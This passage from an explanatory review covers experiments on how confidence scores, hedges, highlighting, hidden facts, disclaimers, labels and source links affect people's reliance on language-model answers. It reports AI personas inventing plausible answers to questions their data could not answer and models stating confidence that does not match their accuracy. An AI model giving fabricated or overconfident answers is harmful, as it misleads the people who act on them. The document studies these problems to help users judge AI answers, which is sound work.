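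"I'm not sure" almost eliminated reliance in this experiment, whereas participants in Kim and colleagues' first-person group still agreed with 73% of the hedged answers. Much of this difference probably comes from the different measures. Someone who looks up an answer and finds that it was right counts as agreeing in Kim and colleagues' experiment but as not relying in this one.

### What readers think the model knows

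Readers judge how likely an answer is to be right even when it contains no explicit hedge. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's confidence. They used expected calibration error to measure how well each matched the answers' accuracy. To calculate it, researchers sort answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

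Suppose a reader is 90% confident in 60 answers, of which 70% are right, and 60% confident in another 40, of which 55% are right. The error is

0.6 × |0.90 − 0.70| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.55| = 0.14

A perfectly calibrated reader would have an error of zero. People who read the models' standard explanations had a much larger error than the models did, on both multiple-choice and short-answer questions. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy.

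The model therefore had useful information about its own reliability that its ordinary prose didn't convey. Blanchard and colleagues cite evidence that matching explanations to a model's internal confidence narrows the gap between how accurate users think the model is and how accurate it actually is. This is a good argument for showing users a measure of the model's confidence, provided that measure is sound.

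As well as having a low calibration error, a useful confidence score must be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, a property researchers call discrimination. If 70% of an assistant's answers are right and it gives every answer a score of 70%, its calibration error is zero, but the scores don't help anyone find the 30% that are wrong.

### Scores for answers, steps and words

A single score covers an entire answer, which may contain both well-supported facts and a guess. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more detailed signals make people more careful. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with fixed answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. One group saw no uncertainty. The other three saw one of these displays:

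- **Whole answer:** a red bar showing the model's own estimate of its uncertainty.
- **Reasoning steps:** a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with a score.
- **Words:** red shading that is darker where the model gave a word a lower probability.

None of the displays significantly increased checking, and the reasoning diagram reduced it. Participants who saw the diagram clicked links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without a signal, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. The researchers suggest that people treated the diagram as a check in itself. The exact rates are doubtful, because separate estimates of link clicks in the diagram group were 12% when the AI was right and 20% when it was wrong, both well below the overall 32%.

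The word shading raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. The increase was about the same for right and wrong answers, roughly the reverse of signal A's effect. Agreement may have risen because most words had little or no shading, which readers may have taken as a sign of high model confidence. Some participants found the shading helpful for deciding what to check, while others called it "visual noise".

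A word's probability also measures how likely the word is to come next, not whether the claim is true. A model could be almost certain that "14" is the next word in a sentence about returns, because so many shops allow 14 days, without any evidence about this shop. The customer would then see no shading on "14", even though it might be wrong.

Accuracy ranged from 62% to 66% across the four groups, with no significant difference. The diagram group checked less and did no worse, so checking probably didn't catch many errors. The researchers chose questions that a search engine couldn't readily answer, and one participant who reported verifying everything carefully got only half of them right.

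The participants were also fairly wary from the start. Without any signal, they agreed with 67% of the AI's answers, compared with 81% in Kim and colleagues' 2023 experiment, which used similar questions. These participants came from a different recruitment platform and nearly all had degrees, so the lower rate doesn't show that the public has become more cautious. But it leaves less overreliance for a signal to reduce. The displays also differed in appearance and in how the researchers calculated the uncertainty, so the level of detail may not explain all the differences in the results.

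### Highlighting or hiding doubtful facts

Highlighting seems to work better when readers can easily check the highlighted fact. In Spatharioti and colleagues' (2023) *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, people chose between two cars using either a traditional search engine or an AI search tool that sometimes gave wrong product information. Some of the AI tool's users saw doubtful information highlighted in colour. Blanchard and colleagues list this kind of highlighting among the cues that have changed people's behaviour. They also note that participants found the AI tool more satisfying even when their decisions were less accurate, so a company relying on satisfaction ratings could miss the lower accuracy.

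Facts about cars are easy to check. Participants with the traditional search engine found the right answers in fewer than four queries on average, because many web pages compare particular pairs of cars. A reader can look up a highlighted fuel-economy figure in a minute. The medical questions were harder to check, which may be why shading didn't improve accuracy there. The car experiments covered only choices between two vehicles, and the AI tool couldn't hold a conversation.

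Software that can identify a doubtful fact could also remove it. Do and Geyer (2025) tested this in *Hide or Highlight* with 148 employees of their company, IBM. Participants read ChatGPT-written biographies of little-known people, in which an average of 43% of the facts were wrong. They then judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and could consult Wikipedia through a link.

| Treatment of the biography | Correct judgements | Belief that the system is trustworthy (1–5) |
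|---|---|---|
| No change | 78% | 3.22 |
| Doubtful facts highlighted in orange | 66% | 3.23 |
| Sound facts highlighted in blue | 78% | 3.31 |
| Doubtful facts removed and marked "[..]" | 86% | 3.87 |
| Doubtful facts made vague | 90% | 3.87 |

Hiding doubtful facts, by either method, led to significantly better judgements than highlighting them in orange, and to more trust than any of the three designs that left them visible. Ratings of completeness didn't differ significantly, even when text was missing. None of the designs did significantly better or worse than the unchanged biography on correct judgements, so the experiment doesn't establish that highlighting does harm. (Bo and colleagues' three-way comparison sets highlighting against a disclaimer and belongs with the experiments on warnings.)

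The comparison favours hiding in two ways. First, the researchers used human fact-checkers' labels to decide which facts were doubtful and edited the vague versions by hand, whereas real software would sometimes hide a true fact and leave a false one. Second, participants in the hiding groups judged wrong statements that no longer appeared in the biography in their original form, and a false claim is easier to reject when the AI hasn't just made it.

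Making a fabricated claim vaguer can also leave the fabrication in place. If software changed "You can return opened headphones within 14 days" to "You can return opened headphones for a limited time", the sentence would no longer contain a wrong number. But it would still be false if the shop doesn't accept opened headphones, and the customer would have fewer details to check. Removing the sentence and marking the gap would be safer, although the mark alone wouldn't show her where to find the rule.

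### Saying that no data exist

The most direct way to signal that a source is missing is to say so. Kaate, Salminen and colleagues (2025) studied AI-generated personas in *You Always Get an Answer*. These personas are imaginary customers that a model plays, using survey data, so that product researchers can question them. Each of 54 users had to ask the personas several questions, including one that the survey data couldn't answer.

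Kaate and colleagues report that the personas gave a plausible but wrong answer to the unanswerable question 52% of the time, and that users accepted 57% of those answers. About 30% of the unanswerable questions therefore ended with a user believing a fabricated answer. The earlier calculation about the headphones shop assumed rates of 60% and 70%, which give 42%, so its assumptions were somewhat pessimistic.

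Users were significantly more likely to get the unanswerable question wrong when the persona had invented an answer. This supports telling users when there are no data. But the result doesn't show whether the statement itself helped, because users who were told there were no data also had no false answer to accept. To test that, researchers would have to attach the statement to an invented answer and see whether users still believed it.

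Blanchard and colleagues doubt that an organisation's assistant would volunteer such a statement, and the personas' record supports this doubt. Software can add the statement automatically when a search returns nothing. The headphones question is harder because the search does return a policy, so the software would have to detect that the context is insufficient, as Joren and colleagues define it.

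### When the model's own doubt is wrong

A serious objection to confidence signals is that models often misjudge their own reliability. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) reports a preregistered study in which current models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. The models were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. A score based on this confidence would therefore give people too little warning on hard questions, where they need it most, and cause needless doubt on easy ones.

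Calibration also depends on the form of the question. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (2025) reports that larger models became significantly better calibrated when the question came with a list of possible answers, while smaller models struggled to estimate their uncertainty. Customers who ask a shop's chatbot about the return period don't supply such a list, so a model that looks well calibrated on a multiple-choice test may do worse there.

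Verbal hedges add another source of error, because a model may have a reasonable internal estimate but choose words that don't match it. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) found that models largely fail to express their internal uncertainty faithfully, but it also offers prompts that substantially improve the match. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) also questions whether such words reliably indicate confidence. Even if the words matched the model's estimate perfectly, they would still reflect any overconfidence in it.

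*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested how readers are affected when hedges are attached to the wrong answers. The 210 participants judged recorded moves from a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI has to pick it out from 24 similar ones. The AI had picked the right piece only 36% of the time. Most participants saw the AI's message but not the board, and decided whether to accept the move.

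| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message with a precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with hedges on about half the wrong moves and no right ones | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and the board | 65% | 30% |

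With the original message, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones at all. A precise description helped considerably even without a hedge, because people could compare it with the piece they had in mind. The well-placed hedges then reduced acceptance of wrong moves to 36%, but the researchers needed the answer key to know where to put them.

The more realistic hedges appeared when the model's belief was spread widely across the pieces. Of the 42 moves that received one, 29 (69%) were wrong. About 64% of all moves were wrong, so placing the hedges at random would have done nearly as well. Acceptance of right moves dropped from 87% to 49% when they were hedged. Participants accepted wrong moves without a hedge more often than the group that saw only descriptions did (62% against 56%). The difference is small, but people who have seen some hedges might reasonably read an unhedged answer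 as a sure one.

In a separate test, the researchers gave the models pieces that closely resembled the right one. Errors rose sharply, but the models' uncertainty barely changed, because they tended to choose a single lookalike with nearly the same confidence. This is worrying when the right source is missing, because retrieval often supplies a closely related document. An assistant that applied the rule for unopened headphones to opened ones might show no more uncertainty than if it had found the correct rule.

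Poelitz and colleagues say that hedging did not improve accuracy in the earlier medical experiment. That is true when hedged and unhedged answers are compared within each group, but in the main comparison the first-person group was more accurate than the group without hedges. The two experiments are easier to reconcile than their description suggests, because the medical participants could respond to a hedge by looking for better evidence, even though the hedges were random, while the puzzle participants could only judge a recorded move and say what they would do next.

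### The cost of acting on a signal

How accurate a signal needs to be depends on how the reader responds to it. A reader who rejects every flagged answer loses a correct answer with each false alarm, while one who checks flagged answers loses only the time spent checking. In the puzzle experiment, asking the AI to explain or verify its move counted as not accepting it, so some of the apparent rejections of correct moves might have done little harm in a live game.

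The earlier rule for when a check is worthwhile gives a rough minimum. Take the same $60 headphones and the same 50% chance that a call reveals an error, and suppose the call takes time worth $5. If a share q of the flagged answers is wrong, calling is worthwhile when

q × 0.5 × $60 > $5

so more than one in six flagged answers must be wrong. A fairly crude flag could meet that standard, provided it doesn't appear so often that customers stop reading it.

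Even an accurate flag wouldn't make it worthwhile for the customer to check the returns policy, because she couldn't find the error there. Telling her "Our policy has no rule on opened goods" and giving her the help desk's number would save her a useless check and direct her to someone who may know the answer.

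## Experiments on warnings and labels

A hedge or a highlight marks a particular answer or word. Most chat assistants also display a fixed notice, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." A business can add such a notice in minutes, without measuring the model's confidence or knowing which answers are wrong.

Notices of this general type fall into four kinds, shown here with invented wording for the headphones shop.

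| Kind of notice | Example | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Standing warning | "This assistant can make mistakes." | Answers, advice and a persuasive article |
| Origin label | "AI-generated" | Headlines and articles |
| Status label | "Unverified. Not official shop policy." | Nothing in the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate |
| Targeted description | "This assistant is often wrong about opened or damaged goods." | AI-assisted tasks in three domains |

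Only standing warnings and targeted descriptions have been tested much on advice that people use to make decisions. People reading a headline or an opinion article usually have nothing to decide, so results from those settings may not apply to a customer who has a box to open.

### Warnings on true and false answers

The best result for standing warnings comes from *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), which asked 419 people in the United States to rate the accuracy of answers to general questions. ChatGPT wrote three versions of each answer: a correct one, one with a subtle invention and one with an obvious invention. In one example, the correct answer was "white", the subtle invention was "pale violet hue", and the obvious one was neon green, supposedly a closely guarded secret of the world's space agencies.

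Each participant saw 18 answers, six of each type. About half the participants saw a notice with every answer that responses "may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", based on ChatGPT's own notice.

| Type of answer | Accuracy rating without warning (1–5) | Accuracy rating with warning (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtle invention | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Obvious invention | 2.56 | 2.30 |

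The warning lowered ratings of the false answers but did not change ratings of the correct ones. The share of subtle fabrications that people rated as inaccurate rose from 25% to 32%, and the share of obvious ones rose from 48% to 57%. This result is unexpected under the truth-default account, which predicts that such a notice will seldom cause doubt.

A likely reason is that the warned participants made more use of what they already knew. Nahar and colleagues suggest that their participants may have been better than the general public at telling truth from falsehood, and that motivation can't help people who lack the knowledge to spot an error. Most people can judge whether neon green is plausible, but a customer who has never seen the shop's rule on opened headphones has nothing to compare the 14 days with.

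The setting also made the warning more likely to work. Two-thirds of the answers were false, and the researchers asked about accuracy after every one, which itself encourages people to be critical. Participants didn't have to act on any of the answers. The warning made them click "dislike" more often on false answers but had no significant effect on "likes" or "shares". Even with the warning, they missed 68% of the subtle fabrications.

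### Warnings on medical advice

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the standard ChatGPT warning in a randomised trial with 186 fourth-year medical students. The students read three patient descriptions and chose between two diagnoses for each. They then saw feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the diagnosis they had not chosen, and could change their answers. Some students saw the warning prominently displayed with the feedback and others did not.

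The students changed 15.3% of their diagnoses without the warning and 15.9% with it. Kıyak and colleagues think there was little reliance left to reduce. They calculated the weight of advice, which is 0 if people ignore an adviser and 1 if they adopt the advice completely. The students averaged 0.15, about half the 0.30 average in an earlier meta-analysis of advice-taking.

However, the trial doesn't rule out a useful effect. The odds ratio for changing a diagnosis was 1.09, with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 2.59. From a starting rate of 15.3%, that interval corresponds very roughly to rates between 8% and 32%. The warning could therefore have halved or doubled the students' use of the advice without the trial reliably detecting it.

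The study also didn't measure overreliance. The researchers wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, so the advice was never clearly wrong and switching wasn't necessarily a mistake. The warning may have affected how students thought about the advice. Of those who kept their diagnosis, 60% in the warning group explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% in the other group (p = 0.059).

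Wrong advice from AI can mislead doctors even after they have been trained in AI literacy. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 physicians could consult ChatGPT about six fictitious patients, and about 70% did. Physicians whose version of ChatGPT gave advice with deliberate, clinically significant errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who got error-free advice. All of them had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, which is much more warning than a one-line label gives. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

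### A disclaimer against highlighting and an indirect answer

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) provides the most useful comparison, because the researchers tested a disclaimer against two more elaborate designs and counted both the good advice that people rejected and the bad advice they accepted. In the study, 400 people in the United States each answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of beans in two jars. After each first answer, participants saw GPT-4o advice that the researchers had chosen to be good or bad, then answered again. Correct answers earned a small bonus.

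One group saw the advice unchanged. The others saw one of these versions:

- **Disclaimer:** the advice ended with a sentence that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem".
- **Highlighting:** words to which the model had given a low probability appeared in red or pink.
- **Implicit answer:** the advice argued for an answer without stating it, so the reader had to work it out.

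The researchers counted only the cases where the first answer differed from the advice, since someone who already agrees has no decision to make. These are the results for the logic questions. The last column is the first column divided by the second, calculated before rounding, so 1 means people accepted good and bad advice equally often.

| Version | Good advice accepted | Bad advice accepted | Ratio |
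|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

All three versions lowered the acceptance of bad advice, but only the disclaimer did so without also lowering the acceptance of good advice, and only its ratio was significantly better than the ratio for unchanged advice (p = 0.04). Highlighting cut the acceptance of bad advice by 18 points and of good advice by 14. If the two kinds of mistake are equally costly, and p is the chance that the advice is good, highlighting helps on balance when

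18 × (1 − p) > 14 × p

which means when p is below about 56%. For the implicit answer the limit is about 70%. Many assistants are right more often than that on everyday questions, so either design could easily do more harm than good. (The two drops in the acceptance of good advice were not themselves statistically significant, so these limits are rough.)

The disclaimer's advantage is also uncertain. A p-value of 0.04 is weak evidence when three designs are compared with the same control group, and none of the designs differed significantly from the control in the share of correct final answers.

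The advantage disappeared on the jars. No design significantly improved the ratio of good to bad advice accepted. If acceptance means moving essentially all the way to GPT-4o's number, the disclaimer reduced acceptance of bad advice from 32% to 21%, but it also reduced acceptance of good advice from 47% to 39%. The disclaimer seems to have made people more suspicious in general rather than better at judging advice.

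Bo and colleagues suggest that the length and detail of the advice on the jars may have changed how people used it. Another possible reason is that readers who take the disclaimer seriously can check an argument by rereading the logic question, but they can't check a bean count when some of the beans are hidden. They can't check the answer to the headphones question either, because the returns policy doesn't contain the rule.

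The researchers also asked participants how confident they were before and after seeing the advice. On the logic questions, across all versions, confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to follow the advice than after a right one. The disclaimer group was the only one in which people who followed the advice gained significantly less confidence when it was bad than when it was good. Users responded worst to highlighting, rating the advice as less accurate and less helpful and saying it gave them less confidence. The disclaimer lowered only the helpfulness rating and took hardly any extra time to read.

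The experiment differed from ordinary use in two ways. Participants had to commit to their own answer first, which gave them something to weigh against the advice, while most people ask an assistant because they have no answer. The disclaimer was also part of the reply itself, written in the first person, and gave a reason (the model might not know the user's full situation). A line of grey text at the bottom of a window may not work as well.

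### Lower trust in AI without less influence

A notice can make people distrust AI without protecting them from a particular falsehood. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*. They used a one-sided article, written mostly by ChatGPT, in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and high earners benefit everyone. After reading it, participants rated how much they agreed with statements on the subject and how much they trusted AI-generated information.

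The first experiment had 603 participants in six groups. One group saw ChatGPT's standard disclaimer after the article. The disclaimer had no significant effect on their trust in AI or their agreement with the article's claims. In a Bayesian analysis of agreement, the data were nearly six times as likely if the disclaimer had no effect as if it had one.

Before reading the article, another group read a 174-word passage explaining that AI systems pick up human biases and sometimes produce outright falsehoods. Blanchard and colleagues cite this intervention, which is much longer and more specific than the standard disclaimer. Trust in AI fell significantly, but agreement with the article's claims did not.

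In a second experiment with 620 participants, Spearing and colleagues added a 77-word correction after the article. It told readers that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and it listed the main criticisms of the theory. The correction significantly reduced agreement. When participants also read a longer version of the earlier passage, the researchers couldn't distinguish their agreement from that of people who had never read the misleading arguments.

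They explain that the general passage made readers wary but didn't equip them to find the flaws, because few knew enough economics. That fits Nahar and colleagues' finding that a vague warning helped people who could already judge the content. But the difference between the two interventions is less clear than this suggests. In the second experiment, the general passage alone came fairly close to a significant effect (p = 0.07), and its result didn't differ significantly from the correction's. The general passage may have a small effect that groups of about 100 people are too small to detect.

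An opinion article about tax policy is also very different from an answer about a return period. Few people would follow the disclaimer's advice to check "important info" by looking up the effects of tax cuts halfway through a survey, but a customer with $60 at stake has more reason to check.

### Whether disclaimers raise trust by sounding honest

A more serious criticism of disclaimers is that they backfire. An assistant that admits its limits may seem honest, so people may trust it more. Todkar (2026) makes this argument in *The Transparency Trap*, based on a survey in which 52 people gave 378 ratings of short advisory paragraphs on finance, medicine and AI. Some paragraphs had no disclaimer, and others had one in small type at the end, in bold at the end or in a banner at the top.

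The ratings don't support the claim. Respondents rated the disclaimer's influence on their opinion from 1 to 5, and the averages ranged from 3.12 with no disclaimer to 3.40 with the bold one, with no significant effect of placement. The question can't have measured influence very well, since people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12. The claim is also about trust, but the results compare placements only on this question.

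The evidence for the honesty effect comes from the open comments. One respondent took the disclaimer as a sign that the AI knew its own limits, and trusted the paragraph more as a result. Such comments show that some people reason this way, but they can't show that disclaimers raise trust on average. The notice on the AI paragraphs also described them as "general information about AI systems", so it is unclear whether respondents thought they were judging a chatbot's answers.

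The larger experiments better test whether sounding honest makes people more trusting overall, though none was designed to do so. If it did, Nahar and colleagues' warning should have raised accuracy ratings, but it lowered them for false answers and left them unchanged for correct ones. In a trial with a wide margin of error, medical students who saw a warning took ChatGPT's advice no more often than those who didn't. Bo and colleagues' participants rated advice with a disclaimer as less helpful and accepted less of the bad advice. Spearing and colleagues found no significant change in trust.

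An average could still hide a minority who trust the assistant more because of the disclaimer, offset by others who trust it less. Consumer research gives some reason to expect this. Blanchard and colleagues cite Isaac and Grayson (2017), who found that recognising a persuasion tactic can make people find the speaker more credible if the tactic itself seems credible. According to the review, no one had yet studied whether users see a chatbot's disclaimer as that kind of tactic. A proper test would assign the disclaimer at random, ask participants how honest the assistant seems, and check whether those who find it more honest also accept more of its wrong answers.

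### Repeated exposure

Bo and colleagues caution that their result may not last, because people learn to ignore a warning that is usually unfounded, an effect called alarm fatigue. People who use an assistant every day see its warning hundreds of times. The researchers expect disclaimers to work best with new or occasional users, and suggest varying the wording or showing the notice only where errors are common.

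None of these experiments followed people beyond a single session. Nahar and colleagues' participants saw the warning 18 times in about 15 minutes, and the researchers report only averages over the 18 answers, so the effect may have been fading by the end. In Todkar's AI paragraphs, influence scored 3.11 with the top banner and 3.12 without a disclaimer. With such small groups, that difference is not evidence of the "banner blindness" Todkar describes, or of any other effect.

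Bo and colleagues found one indirect clue about how quickly warnings wear off. Participants who used chatbots more often had a better opinion of the advice but didn't rely on it any differently. Frequent users have presumably seen more warnings, and the warnings don't seem to have made them more careful. But they differ from occasional users in many other ways, so only an experiment lasting weeks could settle the question.

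### Labels of origin and status

Origin labels differ from warnings in that they identify text as machine-written. Most of the research on them concerns news. Spearing and colleagues cite experiments in which people rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate, and were less willing to share them, whether or not the headlines were true. This general suspicion protects readers from some falsehoods but also leads them to discount some correct information.

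A notice that combined the two kinds had an even less useful effect, because the effect didn't depend on whether the story was accurate. In an experiment by Kreps and colleagues, also cited by Spearing and colleagues, a disclaimer warned readers that an article might contain misleading information and AI-generated content. Among Democrats, it reduced the credibility only of a story that suited their politics. Among Republicans, it reduced the credibility only of a story that didn't suit theirs.

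In Spearing and colleagues' own experiments, some participants read a misleading article under the byline of a fictitious person, Alex Kennedy, and others read the same article under ChatGPT's name. Agreement with its claims didn't differ significantly between the two groups in either experiment, although the instructions repeated the source twice in bold so that people would notice it. Perhaps a byline matters less when people read several hundred words of argument than when they see only a headline. An unknown writer may also carry no more authority than a chatbot.

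An "AI-generated" label would be nearly redundant for the headphones customer, since she knows she is talking to an AI assistant. It would be more informative on a help page or in an email that she might otherwise attribute to the staff. Even there, it could make her either more or less careful. Blanchard and colleagues cite research by Tully and colleagues (2025) in which people who knew less about AI were more receptive to it, because they were more likely to find it magical. Legally required labels therefore inform readers but do not necessarily make them careful.

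A warning about mistakes may make the customer doubt that 14 days is the shop's usual practice. A status label such as "not official shop policy" is closer to her problem because it makes clear that the shop hasn't committed itself to that period. She may understand this and still believe the answer, so the label might lead her to check with the help desk even if the warning wouldn't. This is only a hypothesis, since none of the 18 studies in the review varied such a label. An experiment would need to ask people both whether they thought the answer was official and whether they thought it was true.

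The nearest evidence comes from Spearing and colleagues' correction, which gave the result of a fact-check on one article. "Unverified" is a much weaker label, since it means only that no one has checked the answer. If a shop put it under every answer, it would become another standing warning. If the software added it only when the retrieved documents didn't support the answer, it would be more informative, but customers might then assume that every unlabelled answer had been verified. The puzzle experiment with hedges showed a slight tendency of this kind.

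### Descriptions of where a system fails

A standing warning does not help the customer choose which answers to check. The rule for when a check is worthwhile illustrates this drawback. In the earlier example, 60 of 1,000 answers are fabrications. Suppose that each question involves $60, and that a phone call has a 50% chance of revealing an error and costs $5 of the customer's time. Suppose also, again with invented figures, that 45 of the 60 fabrications are among the 120 questions about opened or damaged goods.

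| What the notice tells the customer | Chance that the answer is wrong | Value of a call |
|---|---|---|
| Some answers are wrong | 6% | $1.80 |
| Answers about opened or damaged goods are often wrong, and hers is one | 37.5% | $11.25 |
| The same, but her question is about something else | 1.7% | $0.51 |

A customer who believed the standing warning and knew the error rate would still have no reason to call. The targeted notice gives her a reason to call about the 120 questions where most of the errors are, and lets her skip the call for the rest.

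The main experimental support for telling users in which kinds of case an AI system tends to fail comes from an early study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), who gave people such descriptions. Blanchard and colleagues report in their review that the descriptions improved both error detection and appropriate reliance in three domains. They consider this approach more promising than general warnings but call the evidence limited. They also note that even experts may struggle to tell where an AI system will perform poorly, which is a reason to tell users instead of expecting them to work it out.

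Users should trust a system more on the cases it handles well, so the goal of describing its limitations is not to lower trust. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) studies what happens when users learn about a model's limitations, and therefore measures how closely their trust matches the system's actual performance.

Describing where the assistant fails is harder than posting a warning, because the shop has to test the assistant and the results may change whenever the developer updates the model. Missing policies are one of the easier cases, because the staff can list the subjects that no document covers without studying the model. The list stays accurate until somebody writes the missing policies.

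### The case for keeping general warnings

In their June 2026 review, Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt but have "the weakest and most mixed effects" of those they examined. It is fair to call the effects mixed, but there is little evidence that they are the weakest, since only three of the 18 studies in the review's table tested a general warning (Kıyak and colleagues, Spearing and colleagues, and Bo and colleagues).

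Their summary of the third experiment is also harsher than its results warrant. They present it as the most direct evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour, but the disclaimer was the only one of the three designs that significantly improved appropriate reliance, and it did so only on the logic questions. The table also leaves out Nahar and colleagues' experiment, which is the most favourable to warnings. With it, two of the four experiments found some benefit and two found none. In the two that found a benefit, the warning did not significantly reduce people's acceptance of correct answers.

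A general warning is therefore easy to add and probably harmless to the reader, so it is reasonable to keep one, but the benefit may be small. If customers recognised subtle fabrications as often as Nahar and colleagues' participants did, and acted on every one they missed, they would act on about 45 of the 60 fabrications in the earlier calculation without a warning and about 41 with one. Even this estimate may be optimistic when the fabrication is an invented rule that customers have no means of judging.

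Blanchard and colleagues point out that a company that warns its customers usually also advertises its assistant as reliable, which can suppress the doubt the warning is meant to raise. A manager may also assume that the warning has dealt with the problem, or that it will protect the company in court, although its legal value appears to be limited. In the earlier calculation, writing down half of the missing rules would prevent 21 errors, about five times as many as the warning would.

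## Experiments on source links and explanations

Unlike a warning to check the answer, a source link gives readers something to check it against. In the headphones example, the assistant could put a link to the returns policy under its answer, or add a few sentences on why customers have 14 days.

### How a link can help or mislead

A link makes an answer easier to check because the reader doesn't have to find the source herself. It can also make an unchecked answer look established, since a reference in an encyclopedia or a court judgment usually means that somebody has looked the matter up. If a reader notices the link but never opens it, it can make the answer look established without helping her check it.

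The balance depends on how many people open the link. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of customers act on a wrong answer when there is no link. When there is one, 30% of those who open it still act on the answer, and so do 80% of those who don't. If a share c of customers opens the link, the share who act on the wrong answer is

0.30c + 0.80(1 − c)

This is below 70% only if more than 20% of customers open the link.

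The calculation assumes that the linked page exposes the error. The returns policy can't do that, so the link may only make things worse for the headphones customer.

### Explanations and real sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested source links and explanations separately. They use "explanation" to mean the supporting details in an answer, which may not describe how the model arrived at it.

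The researchers began by watching 16 people use ChatGPT to answer three questions each while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of the 48 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in nine of those. They then suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or challenging the answer, but participants changed only three of 47 answers. Sources did help some participants. One question asked how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, and one participant accepted its answer until the sources revealed the mistake.

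In the preregistered main experiment, the researchers gave 308 people in the United States eight hard factual questions, each with two possible answers. A fictitious assistant called Theta answered each question, and half its answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The researchers let participants open the links but told them not to search the web themselves. All the links led to real, relevant pages, most of which seemed accurate.

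| Added to the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two because half the answers were right. In the first row, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones because the researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong.

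Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. When there were no links, they raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points (p = 0.002). Links raised acceptance of right answers by six points and lowered acceptance of wrong answers by ten, and the two effects differed significantly (p = 0.002).

Adding an explanation to the links raised acceptance of right answers by 6.5 points and of wrong answers by 8.7. By the same calculation as for hedges and highlighting, the explanation leads to more correct decisions when more than about 57% of the assistant's answers are right. Most assistants are more accurate than that on everyday questions, so their users would probably make more correct decisions overall with both links and an explanation, although they would also accept more of the wrong answers.

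When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding links also raised people's confidence in their final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7 and cut the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 47%. One participant called the lack of links a "red flag".

People opened at least one link in only 26% of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. The rate in the think-aloud study was 64%, perhaps because a researcher was watching. These are the results of the main experiment when Theta was wrong:

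| Links | Correct final answers |
|---|---|
| None available | 19.5% |
| Available but not opened | 24.2% |
| Opened | 37.0% |

Even participants who opened a link answered incorrectly 63% of the time. The comparison may also overstate the benefit of opening a link, because participants chose whether to open one, and those who did may already have been more careful.

Kim and colleagues also looked at explanations that contradicted themselves. One of Theta's explanations put more than two-thirds of South America's people in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants accepted 70% of the wrong answers with an inconsistent explanation, compared with 83% of those with a consistent one (p = 0.002). But only three of the 12 wrong explanations were inconsistent, and the researchers hadn't assigned the contradictions at random, so those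 three questions may have differed in other ways. An invented return period may not contradict anything else in the reply, so this cue might not help the headphones customer.

### Citations that don't support the claim

Several other studies suggest that citations increase people's trust in an answer whether or not the citations support it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Both increases over no citations were statistically significant, but the difference between one and five was not.

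The citations were bracketed numbers that showed a web address only when a participant moved the mouse over them. Some participants got random addresses taken from other people's questions. Valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no citations. Random ones scored 0.27 points lower than valid ones, or only 0.13 above no citations. Each of the two estimated differences, 0.39 and 0.27, has a standard error of about 0.09, so the 0.13 increase could easily be due to chance. These figures therefore don't establish Ding and colleagues' conclusion that even random citations raise trust.

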